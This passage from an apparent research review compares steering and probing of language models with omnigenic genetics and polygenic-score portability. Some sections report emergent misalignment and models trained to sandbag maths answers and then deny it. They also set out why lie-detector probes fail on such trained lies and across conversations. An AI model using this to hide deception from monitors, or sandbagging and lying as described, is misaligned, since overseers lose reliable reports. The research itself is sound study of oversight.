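In another edit, Nadaf took models that were already misaligned and deleted the part of their fine-tuning weight changes that lay in the persona subspace. That part was only about 0.3% of the total change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce misalignment. In the remaining edit, Nadaf tried to delete the misaligned disposition while keeping the ability to depict bad characters, but the ability fell at least as much as the disposition. Nadaf measured all three edits by the model's preference between fixed answers and did not check what it would write freely.

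These failures are evidence of redundancy, but also evidence that the edits targeted the wrong directions. All three edits were based on the assumption that training changes the weights along the same directions in which the disposition appears in the activations. Nadaf found that the weight changes from fine-tuning were concentrated about a hundredfold in a different set of directions, but did not try deleting those directions after training.

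Choosing components by what fine-tuning changed in them seems to work better. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much each head's changed output moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

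| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In each version, five heads account for much of the effect, especially for financial and sports advice, but a substantial part comes from elsewhere. Only three of the five heads were the same in every version, so these rates don't show how much those three contribute on their own. The test used only nine prompts and included no model trained on code.

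Directions may be redundant, as may the components that write to them. Removing Nadaf's subspace from an already misaligned model while it generated answers reduced misaligned answers only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Other directions may account for the remaining misalignment, or later layers may have written the removed part back. Nadaf removed the subspace at three layers, whereas Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in one model by ablating their direction at every layer. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, found clearer evidence of alternative directions. When they penalised movement along a trait's direction during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

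Training can also compensate for an intervention by pushing back along the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then tested it without steering. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering with random vectors caused no increase. They suggest that training had overcompensated. If steering subtracts 4 from a projection and the task rewards a projection of 1, training will add 5, and all 5 remain when steering stops.

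Ablation doesn't allow this kind of compensation, because it sets the projection to zero however much the weights add along that direction. According to Nadaf's summary, Drake and Eberstadt also ablated a misalignment direction throughout low-rank training on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when a random direction was ablated. The model still learned the narrow coding skill, so broad misalignment can be reduced without losing what the training was meant to teach.

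## How one effective direction can have many causes upstream

Nadaf's experiments on misalignment suggest that one direction can strongly control a behaviour even when many components contribute to it. Geneticists developed a theory with a similar structure to explain why most of the heritability of a typical trait comes from genes with no obvious connection to that trait.

### Core genes and peripheral genes

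*An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) estimates that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height, far more than the 12,111 that Yengo and colleagues later identified. In schizophrenia, variants near genes active in most tissues contributed less per variant than those near genes active mainly in the brain, but more in total because there are so many of them.

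To explain this pattern, Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model, which divides genes into core genes, which act on the trait directly, and peripheral genes, which act on it only by changing what core genes do. Genes regulate one another through a dense network, so almost any gene active in the relevant cells is only a few steps from a core gene and can affect it slightly. Peripheral genes greatly outnumber core genes, so together they account for most of the heritability, even though each has little effect.

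The level of LDL cholesterol in the blood is a relatively well-understood example. The gene APOB encodes the main protein of the particles that carry this cholesterol, and LDLR encodes the receptor that removes them from the blood. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) point out in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* that 57 regions of the genome firmly linked to LDL contain most of the genes behind inherited LDL disorders. But those regions explain only about 20% of the heritability, while all the variants covered by genome-wide association studies explain about 80%.

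Liu and colleagues also made the definition of a core gene stricter, counting a gene as core only if its product affects the trait without acting through the regulation of another gene. Anyone who knew the sequence and activity of all the core genes would therefore learn nothing more about the trait from the peripheral ones. But a good place to intervene need not be a core gene. PCSK9 is an important target for cholesterol drugs, yet it is peripheral by this definition because it works by breaking down the LDL receptor.

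### Why distant variants dominate

A genetic variant can change a gene's activity from nearby, usually by altering the DNA that controls the gene, or from far away, by acting through other genes. Each distant variant has a much weaker effect, but together they account for about 70% of the heritability of gene activity, with estimates from people, mice, flies and yeast mostly between 60% and 90%. They are also hard to find. In *Trans-eQTLs reveal the architecture of human gene regulatory networks*, Warmerdam, Westra and colleagues studied 43,301 blood samples and found nearby variants affecting 94.7% of active genes but distant ones affecting only 56.2%.

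Liu and colleagues assume that a trait is a weighted sum of the activities of its core genes. Its genetic variance is then

Σⱼ γⱼ²Nⱼ + Σⱼ γⱼ²Dⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ 2γⱼγₖCⱼₖ

where γⱼ is the effect of core gene j on the trait, Nⱼ and Dⱼ are the variances in its activity due to nearby and distant variants, and Cⱼₖ is the genetic covariance between the activities of genes j and k. Unless two core genes are neighbours in the genome, no variant can be near both, so the covariances come from distant variants.

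Suppose a trait has ten core genes with γ = 1, N = 0.3 and D = 0.7, and every pair has a covariance of 0.2. Nearby variants contribute 10 × 0.3 = 3, and distant variants contribute 10 × 0.7 = 7 through single genes. Distant variants also contribute 45 × 2 × 0.2 = 18 through the 45 pairs, so they account for 25 of the total of 28, or about 89%. With no covariance, the total would be 10 and the distant share 70%. With 100 core genes and the same covariance, the total would be 30 + 70 + 1,980 = 2,080 and the distant share nearly 99%. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of genes, so even a weak shared influence accounts for most of the total when there are many genes.

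The covariances raise the distant share above 70% only if they mostly add to the trait's variance. If half of them raised the variance and half lowered it by the same amount, the share would stay at 70%. Liu and colleagues report roughly equal numbers of positive and negative genetic correlations between genes. Even among the 10% of gene pairs with the most closely correlated activity, the average genetic correlation was 0.12. The 0.2 in the example is therefore high, and how far the distant share exceeds 70% in real traits is an open question.

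### Objections and tests

Wray and colleagues objected in 2018 that the model makes common diseases look simpler than they are. Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, list further criticisms: the division of genes into core and peripheral may be too crude, the model leaves out interactions between genes and the environment, and it offers no clear way to identify peripheral genes or measure their contributions. The finding that height variants cluster in about a fifth of the genome also counts against the claim that nearly every active gene matters. Reviewers of *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a study that used the model, complained that the model "remains vague and untested".

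In *The Omnigenic Model*, Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) answered an earlier round of criticism. One objection was that a diagnosis such as schizophrenia may combine several distinct diseases, which would make its genetics look more complicated than they are. They replied that merging a few diseases could not produce so many contributing genes unless each disease already involved most of the genome. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* later supported this reply by finding that even the level of urate, a single molecule, depends on a huge number of variants. Another critic suggested that some variants change the state of a whole cell instead of acting through particular core genes, and Boyle and colleagues accepted that both could happen.

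The model is easiest to test when biologists already know a core gene. In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) studied the average amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell. They used an earlier experiment that reduced the activity of 9,498 genes, one at a time, in leukaemia cells related to red blood cell precursors. For each gene, they compared how reducing its activity affected the haemoglobin gene HBA1 in these cells with how carrying a broken copy of the gene affects haemoglobin in people.

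A gene's effect on HBA1 was correlated with its effect on the trait in people (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷), and the correlation was stronger for HBA1 than for any other gene active in the cells. Seven of the ten genes with the largest effects in people also changed HBA1, all in the expected direction. This is good evidence that many genes influence the trait through one gene close to it. But with 9,498 genes, a correlation of only about 0.05 would give such a p-value in a simple test, so the influence through HBA1 may be a small part of what these genes do.

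For most diseases, researchers must first find the core genes. In *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025) trained a machine-learning system on 379 genes known to cause disorders resembling ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. They identified 693 confident core genes, including the original 379. In about a third of the experiments that reduced another gene's activity, the core genes as a group shifted differently from peripheral genes, while random groups of genes showed almost no such response.

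That result supports the idea that many influences converge on core genes. However, the system chose core genes partly by their position in networks of interacting genes, which may have produced some of the convergence. Ratajczak and colleagues also found that different interventions mostly changed the core genes in unrelated patterns. Influences can therefore converge on a limited set of genes without converging on one quantity.

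### A projection as a sum of writers

The idea that the omnigenic model applies to language models is an inference from how transformers work, and no study has established it. Slate Star Codex's 2018 essay *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* had already applied the model to depression, noting that a drug can help someone whose depression began with a bereavement. A treatment can work without acting on the original cause, and steering may work the same way.

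The formula that splits a projection into the outputs of layers can go further, because each attention layer's output is itself a sum over its heads:

x·v = e·v + Σ h·v + Σ m·v

where e is the embedding, each h is what one head writes and each m is the output of one feed-forward network. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, 32 feed-forward networks and one embedding, which makes 1,057 terms at the end of the last layer. This sum is exact, whereas Liu and colleagues had to assume that the effects of core genes add up.

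If cᵢ is the contribution of component i, the variance of the projection across prompts is

Var(x·v) = Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ<ₖ 2Cov(cᵢ, cₖ).

The covariance terms work as they do for core genes. Suppose 1,000 components each contribute a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.01. The components' own variances add up to 1,000 and the covariances to 9,990, for a total of 10,990. Holding one component at its average would lower the total by about 21, or 0.2%, which most experiments would miss. Such small correlations are plausible because all the components read from the same residual stream, so a threatening phrase in a prompt could affect many of them slightly.

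The standard deviation of this projection is about 105, so adding 105v to the activation moves the projection by one standard deviation, whichever components normally produce it. Changing the activation along this one direction can therefore be an effective way to change behaviour even if a thousand components each contribute weakly to the projection.

In this comparison, the projection corresponds to the activity of a core gene, and the components that write to it correspond to the gene's regulators. The strict definition of a core gene suggests an experiment in which researchers hold the projection at a fixed value, change what happens upstream, and check whether the behaviour still changes. If it does, the direction isn't the only route to that behaviour. Refusal in general has other routes, because models with an ablated safety direction still refused many requests for other reasons.

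The sum attributes each contribution only to the component that writes it. If an early head detects a threat and causes a later head to write along v, the sum attributes the whole contribution to the later head. A projection with only a few large terms can therefore have many upstream causes.

### Where the writers are few

Some dispositions are written by far fewer components than the 1,000 in the example. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that write six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They computed a difference in means for the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, and for the residual stream.

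The persona direction in the residual stream changed sharply when one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) added its output, and it stayed nearly constant afterwards. Adding the persona vector to the output of one layer at a time had a large effect only at these same layers, except for one persona in Qwen, for which layer 19 worked best.

They then measured how much each head in the layer contributed. Let hᵢ be the difference in means for what head i writes, and a the difference in means for the whole attention output. The head's score is

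sᵢ = hᵢ·a.

Because the hᵢ add up to a, the scores hᵢ · a add up to |a|², and each head's share is its score divided by |a|². For example, if three heads write (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0), then a = (4, 0), the scores are 12, 8 and −4, and the shares are 75%, 50% and −25%. The last head writes against the persona, which you can't see from the total alone.

In each model, the same three heads (out of 1,024 in Llama) stood out for all six personas. In 20 of 24 comparisons with other places to steer, steering only these heads gave the best balance between staying coherent and expressing or suppressing a persona. Izawa and colleagues also prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in two other layers. The persona scores fell sharply, but not when they removed random heads.

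This is strong evidence against a thousand equally weak contributors, at least for prompted personas in these two models. It doesn't show that three heads supply most of the projection, because the scores cover only one layer's attention output, not the other layers or any of the feed-forward networks. The ablation experiment also involved heads from three layers. In two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, several attention layers contained such heads. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread the function more widely, but these two also had different architectures, so size may not be the reason.

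The three heads also aren't specific to one trait, since they write both evil and humorous personas. They may be a common route by which style instructions reach the reply. In these experiments the persona came from a system prompt, and many components may have helped interpret that prompt before the three heads passed on the result.

Haseeb and Tahir's results on emergent misalignment are similar, since five heads accounted for much but not all of the effect. For both prompted personas and emergent misalignment, a few components seem to contribute strongly to the direction, and an unknown number contribute weakly. Researchers could describe this distribution better by computing every component's share of the projection onto the direction at one layer.

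### The gateway hypothesis

Persona directions may also have many effects downstream. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose that they are gateway features, single directions that control access to a wide range of behaviours already encoded in the weights. On this view, a model could already give bad medical advice before it was trained on insecure code, and the training moves it along a direction that makes such advice accessible.

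Genetics has a counterpart in master regulators, peripheral genes that influence many core genes in a coordinated way. Liu and colleagues give the example of KLF14. A variant near this gene raises the risk of diabetes and changes KLF14's activity, which in turn changes the activity of 385 other genes in fat tissue. If the gateway hypothesis is right, a persona direction resembles a master regulator as much as a core gene, because its effects spread out again before reaching behaviour.

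Beckmann and Butlin support the hypothesis with studies in which steering worked in a narrow band of middle layers and had almost no effect in late ones. They take this as a sign that the model must set the direction before it selects among the behaviours that direction controls. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because any vector added late, whatever it represents, has few layers left through which to affect the output.

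Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and others on a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. The direction responded strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the same direction responded strongly to phishing. The persona was therefore one cause of the projection onto this direction. Directions can apparently influence one another, so counting the components that write to a direction would miss some of the causes upstream.

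Another part of the gateway hypothesis is that persona directions shape behaviour in most contexts. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' findings that the misalignment direction depended on the format of the training data and that harm was concentrated on prompts resembling that data. If there is a gateway, some kinds of training apparently activate it only for some prompts, or use a different gateway.

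A transformer stores information about each word it processes, and attention heads retrieve it when the model computes later words. Beckmann and Butlin found causes of a persona in the information stored for earlier words. They took a conversation in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. At 16 layers, they shifted the information stored for the model's own earlier words by about 15% along the Assistant axis.

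When Beckmann and Butlin asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited version always called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions, the edit lowered a score for the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0-to-9 scale. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary and suggest that the persona at any moment depends partly on what the model stored over many earlier words, even if only a few attention heads retrieve it.

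### Self-repair after ablation

Removing one component at a time can give the wrong count of contributors when the model compensates for the loss. In self-repair, later components change their outputs after an ablation and restore some of what it removed. Suppose an early head writes 4 along a direction, and a later component adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 5, which is normally 1. If a researcher ablates the head, the later component adds 5 instead. The total stays the same, so the head appears to contribute nothing, although it normally supplies 80% of the total.

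Self-repair differs from ordinary redundancy, in which several components already write enough along the direction before the ablation. In Nadaf's weight edits, the persona subspace could have survived for either reason. Researchers could find out which by measuring what every component writes along the direction before and after the edit. The cause was redundancy if the other components' contributions stayed the same, and self-repair if they grew.

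When Izawa and colleagues removed heads in several layers together, the persona scores fell sharply, so any self-repair was incomplete. Ablating a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, avoids the problem of self-repair but doesn't show which components normally write the direction.

### Limits of the genetic comparison

Steering directions are more like genetic variants that have real effects but explain little than like candidate genes. In the autoimmune disease lupus, the variant with the strongest association multiplies the odds of the disease by 1.87 but accounts for only about 1% of the total genetic effect on risk, according to *Discovery of core genes for systemic lupus erythematosus*. Border and colleagues found that the large effects reported for candidate genes did not exist, whereas many steering effects are large, repeatable and absent with random vectors.

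The omnigenic model's mathematics also depends on effects adding up. This is a reasonable approximation for tiny genetic effects, but simulations by Ratajczak and colleagues suggest that strong changes to two core genes often dampen or alter each other's effects. The departure from additivity is clearer in language models, where Yap found that increasing the strength of steering reversed its effect on tool use. Behaviour depends nonlinearly on the projection and the rest of the activation, so a component that supplies 10% of the projection's variance could account for much more or less than 10% of the variance in behaviour.

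Natural selection acts most strongly against variants with large effects, so these tend to stay rare. Liu and colleagues note that the most important genes may therefore contribute less to heritability than we would expect. Training, by contrast, doesn't generally remove strong components, and safety training may create them, as it seems to have done for refusal. So it wouldn't be surprising if dispositions had fewer and stronger contributors than height does.

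Ota and colleagues could reduce the activity of genes in leukaemia cells, but had to rely on naturally broken genes to learn about effects in people. Language model researchers can study natural variation and intervene in the same system. They can record what each component outputs across thousands of ordinary prompts, then hold one or more components at their average outputs, rerun the same prompts and measure how much variation in behaviour disappears. This would show directly whether a disposition has few causes or many, which geneticists can only estimate for human traits.

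Such an experiment first needs a defined population. If the population is a set of prompts given to one model, the weights are fixed and all the variation comes from the prompts. Components are then more like the pathways through which causes act than like genetic variants. If the population is a set of fine-tuned copies of one model, the weight changes differ between copies, as genetic variants do between people. Models from different developers are harder to compare, because an attention head in one has no natural counterpart in another. They are also often trained on similar data, so they are less independent than unrelated people.

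The choice of population can reverse a conclusion about what accounts for most of the variation in a projection. Suppose that the projection has a variance of 1 between fine-tuned copies of a model and a variance of 4 between prompts, and that the two add up. Differences in weights then account for 20% of the variation. If researchers tested the same models on more uniform prompts, and the variance between prompts fell to 0.25, those differences would account for 80%.

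## Why predictors lose accuracy outside the setting they were built on

The choice of population matters for prediction as well as for explaining variation. Geneticists estimate the weights of a polygenic score in one group of people, and the same weights usually predict less well in another. Probes trained on one set of prompts have the same problem with other prompts. Geneticists have studied this problem for longer and can partly separate its causes.

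### How much accuracy polygenic scores lose

Most participants in genome-wide association studies have European ancestry. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) tested polygenic scores for 52 traits, all built from European samples, on people of other ancestries. A score's relative accuracy is the share of trait variation it explained in those people divided by the share it explained in Europeans. The figures for the two groups of traits come only from the UK Biobank.

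| Ancestry | Relative accuracy, all traits | Blood measurements | Cognition and education | Share of the loss due to linkage disequilibrium and variant frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 51% | 65% | 43% | 25% |
| East Asian | 37% | 62% | 15% | 34% |
| African | 24% | 36% | 12% | 82% |

A score that explains 10% of the variation among Europeans would therefore explain about 2.4% among people of African ancestries. The loss can be even larger for behaviour. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (Saunders, Vrieze and Liu, 2026) found that European-based scores for smoking and drinking had an average relative accuracy of 3.8% in people of African ancestries.

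Accuracy also declines gradually within these broad groups. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) calculated each person's genetic distance from the centre of the British sample used to build the scores. Averaged over 84 traits, the correlation between this distance and accuracy was −0.95. Among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth. Accuracy in that most distant tenth was about the same as in the nearest tenth of Hispanic Latino people, so the boundary between the two groups is a poor guide to where a score stops working.

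### Markers and causes

A variant in a polygenic score is usually a marker, which predicts the trait because people tend to inherit it together with a nearby causal variant. This correlation is called linkage disequilibrium. Its strength depends on a population's history because chromosomes exchange segments in each generation, which gradually separates variants that were once inherited together.

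Suppose a causal variant explains 1% of the variation in a trait, and its correlation with the marker is 0.9. The marker then explains 0.9² × 1%, or 0.81%. In a second population, where the correlation is 0.4, the marker explains 0.4² × 1%, or 0.16%, about 20% of the earlier figure. The causal variant has the same effect in both populations, so a score that used it directly would have lost no accuracy.

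Differences in variant frequency between populations reduce accuracy even when the score includes the causal variant. By Fisher's formula, a variant with effect a contributes 0.5a² to the variance at a frequency of 0.5, but only 0.18a² at a frequency of 0.1. This loss occurs often because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, association studies most easily detect variants that are common in their own samples, and these are often rarer elsewhere.

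Alemu and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a score would lose if populations differed only in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency. In African ancestries, these two differences account for 82% of the loss, or about 62 of the 76 percentage points. They alone would have reduced relative accuracy to roughly 38%, and other factors reduced it further to 24%. In South Asian ancestries, they account for only about 12 of the 49 points lost. Different environments, different effects of the same variants and confounding could all contribute to the rest. These estimates are approximate because most of the causal variants are unknown and the calculation has to use likely candidates.

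The marker calculation needs only one causal variant, so a loss of accuracy isn't evidence that a trait has many causes. Even a variant with a large effect is of little use for prediction in a population where hardly anyone carries it. For example, a variant in the gene ALDH2 strongly affects how the body processes alcohol, and it is common in East Asian populations but extremely rare in others. Mainly because of this variant, a score built from about 161,000 East Asian participants predicted drinking among East Asians far better than any other drinking score that Saunders and colleagues tested, including one built from 2.4 million Europeans.

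### Differences within one ancestry

Polygenic scores vary in accuracy even within a genetically similar group, so ancestry is not the whole explanation. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues, 2020) reports this for 337,536 people in the UK Biobank's "White British" category, among whom linkage disequilibrium and variant frequencies hardly differ. A score for diastolic blood pressure was about 1.15 times as accurate for women as for men. One for body mass index was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. One for years of schooling was twice as accurate in the quarter with the lowest socioeconomic status as in the quarter with the highest.

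The same variants seemed to matter in every group, since genetic correlations between groups were close to 1, but their effects were larger in the groups with higher accuracy. If more varied environments explained the lower accuracy in some groups, heritability should have been lower where the trait varied more, and it wasn't. Mostafavi and colleagues chose these three traits because they expected differences, so the results show that such variation can be large, but not how common it is.

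Prediction accuracy also falls in different ways for different traits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, compared 15 traits and found that accuracy for height fell steadily with genetic distance, while accuracy for weight peaked at intermediate distances. Accuracy for white blood cell counts dropped almost to zero even at short distances. When they re-estimated the effects of the variants in the scores among people fairly close to the original sample, the effects of 31.7% of the variants changed sign for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of blood fat. They suggest that selection by changing infections may have altered the genetics of immunity unusually fast.

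### Population structure and family studies

A score can also include variants that have no effect on the trait, because of confounding by population structure. Suppose a variant has no effect on height, but its frequency is 0.3 in the south of a country and 0.5 in the north, where people are 2 cm taller because of their diet. In a sample with equal numbers from both regions, each copy of the variant would appear to add 0.4 cm to height, about eight times the half-millimetre effect of a typical variant that does affect height. The variant would help to predict height in that country, but not in one where diet and ancestry are unrelated.

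Researchers usually correct for measures of ancestry, but the correction can be incomplete, as it seemed to be for education in the sequencing study. Family-based studies largely avoid the problem by comparing siblings, who share parents and usually a home. Each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a variant at random. In the example, siblings with more copies would be no taller than those with fewer, so the false effect would disappear. Comparing siblings also removes the effects of the parents' genes on the home, which can look like effects of the child's genes in an ordinary study.

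Alemu and colleagues compared ordinary and family-based scores for 24 traits. For body mass index, relative accuracy in African ancestries was 5% with the ordinary score and 34% with the family-based one. This was the only improvement that remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The family-based design removes a source of bias, but family-based studies are currently much smaller, so their weights are much noisier. In African ancestries, 19 of the 24 family-based scores explained no detectable variation.

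Estimating effects within families also doesn't distinguish markers from causal variants, because siblings inherit long stretches of DNA intact and a marker is inherited along with its causal variant. Scores from family studies can therefore still lose accuracy when linkage disequilibrium changes.

### What a lie detector reads

Anything that accompanies lying in a probe's training data, such as an instruction to deceive, is the counterpart of a marker. Suppose half of the answers are lies, half contain a cue, and the correlation between the two is 0.9 in the training data. A probe that relies only on the cue classifies 95% of the training answers correctly. Its accuracy drops to 70% in a setting where the correlation is 0.4, and to 30% where it is −0.4. This can happen even if the model represents its own dishonesty the same way in every setting.

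Liars' Bench, a set of labeled lies and honest replies that Kretschmar and others released in 2025, allows a direct test because it contains several types of lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes for four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, using one type of lie, in which a system prompt tells the model to lie about simple facts. With the most training data and access to the most layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same type, but 0.67 on other types.

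The drop in accuracy varied with the type of lie. In the Llama model, AUROC fell least, by 0.18, for a game in which the model misdescribes itself to convince someone. AUROC fell by 0.49, to chance, when the model answered differently under pressure than in neutral conditions. The game's system prompts can tell the model to lie, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect that instruction. They excluded the system prompt's text from the probes' input, but a model's activations while it replies still reflect what it read earlier.

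More information sometimes made transfer worse. For lies under pressure, a probe did best with the text and eight numbers summarising the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and slightly worse when it also used hidden layers. Transfer also declined when the training set grew beyond about 560 conversations, while accuracy on the original type of lie kept rising. A larger genetic study of a single population has a similar limit, because it estimates that population's markers more precisely without bringing them closer to the causes.

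Some of the drop may come from incorrect labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found errors in the labels for lies under pressure. They also argue that many models trained to lie may not believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have learned only the phrase. They therefore trained 13 reasoning models to have hidden behaviours, such as deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. These models mention the behaviour in their private reasoning but deny it when asked.

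Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
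| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

To find out what caused the losses, the researchers used prompts to produce one of the hidden behaviours, secretly assuming that the user is a man or a woman. The first and third detectors also did badly on the prompted version, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason they failed. This kind of lie was unlike the ones they had learned from. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its loss. So two detectors with similar overall results failed for different reasons, much as polygenic scores lose accuracy for different reasons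 in people of African and South Asian ancestry.

### Matched prompts and siblings

Many probe datasets pair an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. This holds the topic constant, as comparing siblings holds the family constant, but the comparison is otherwise weaker. Siblings inherit genetic variants at random, so which sibling has a variant is unrelated to the family's circumstances, including unmeasured ones. But researchers choose how the prompts in a pair differ, and often every dishonest answer comes with an instruction to deceive.

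Von Klinski and colleagues built stricter pairs, with a true and a false answer after the same character prompt. These are closer to a sibling comparison, but true and false answers still differ in other ways, such as the probability the model assigns them. To separate truth from probability, they showed the model example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made the next wrong answer more probable than the right one. Another test used a character who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13 but was not instructed to say so. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of these two tests or the obedience test.

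Matched prompts remove confounding by the context but not by features that accompany falsehood itself, so they have the same remaining weakness as family studies. A researcher has to think of each such feature and construct examples that separate it from lying. But the researcher can generate as many of these examples as needed with a model, while geneticists have to find more siblings to enlarge a family study.

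### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe can stop working within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to tell correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model it was opposite day and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe rated incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones.

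Because the probe might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that followed the facts in both settings. They tested it on two longer conversations, one in which the model comes to claim consciousness and one in which it discusses chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new direction still separated correct from incorrect answers on general science questions, but the separation reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's behaviour also changed, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%.

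Replaying a script from another source had an effect similar to that of a conversation the model wrote itself. Science-fiction stories clearly labeled as fiction had a much smaller effect. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the projections moved back and forth with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction follows the model's current role rather than a change in its beliefs.

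Whether the probe has failed depends on the definition of lying. If a lie is a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, as von Klinski and colleagues define it, the probe misses the falsehoods that a long conversation has led the model to assert. If a lie has to contradict what the model represents as true at that moment, the probe may be working correctly. A developer who tested such a probe only on general knowledge questions would see no problem.

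Steering is affected too, and in some cases the same intervention had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. The study covers only a few conversations, and most of them are extreme. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

### Moving probes and vectors to other models

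Developers update models often and would prefer not to retrain every probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of prompts. A rotation of 35° still leaves a cosine of 0.82, so the old probe can keep most of the separation between the two classes.

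A probe can transfer well between models even if it partly detects the wrong thing. These probes also flagged 29–42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were not. They were partly detecting the appearance of harm, and that signal was still present after the update, like the other signals they relied on.

Other kinds of training can move a direction further. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. The direction that separated reasoning tasks from factual questions had a cosine of only about 0.45 with its earlier version, a rotation of about 63°. A new probe still separated the tasks perfectly, so the information survived, but this doesn't show that the old probe would have worked. A classifier that only counted words also reached 0.99, so the tasks were easy to tell apart.

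Steering vectors seem to lose more than the probes in Tsatsos's study did. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's mathematics, then took those trained on chat and maths versions of base models and applied them to the base models. The transferred vectors gave 28–74% of the improvement from the base models' own vectors. The "evil" vector that Zeng and colleagues took from a related model also transferred.

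Unrelated models have activation spaces of different sizes, so a direction from one model must be translated before it can be used in another. Researchers can run the same ordinary text through both models and fit a matrix M that predicts model B's activations from model A's. A steering vector v from model A then becomes Mv in model B. Sadeghi and Becker show that a probe needs a different translation. It has to score model B's activations, so researchers fit a second matrix R that predicts A's activations from B's. Applying A's probe w to these predicted activations is the same as using the probe Rᵀw in model B. This is the general form of the change of units described earlier.

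Vectors translated from one model to another vary in how well they work. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that make a small Gemma model answer in another language worked well in a larger Gemma model for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that translating vectors for various concepts with a pure rotation preserved much of their effect, while an unrestricted linear fit gave weaker and less consistent effects. Vectors for languages and topics are probably easier to translate than vectors for honesty, because models trained on similar text are more likely to represent languages and topics in similar ways.

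### Groups and single cases

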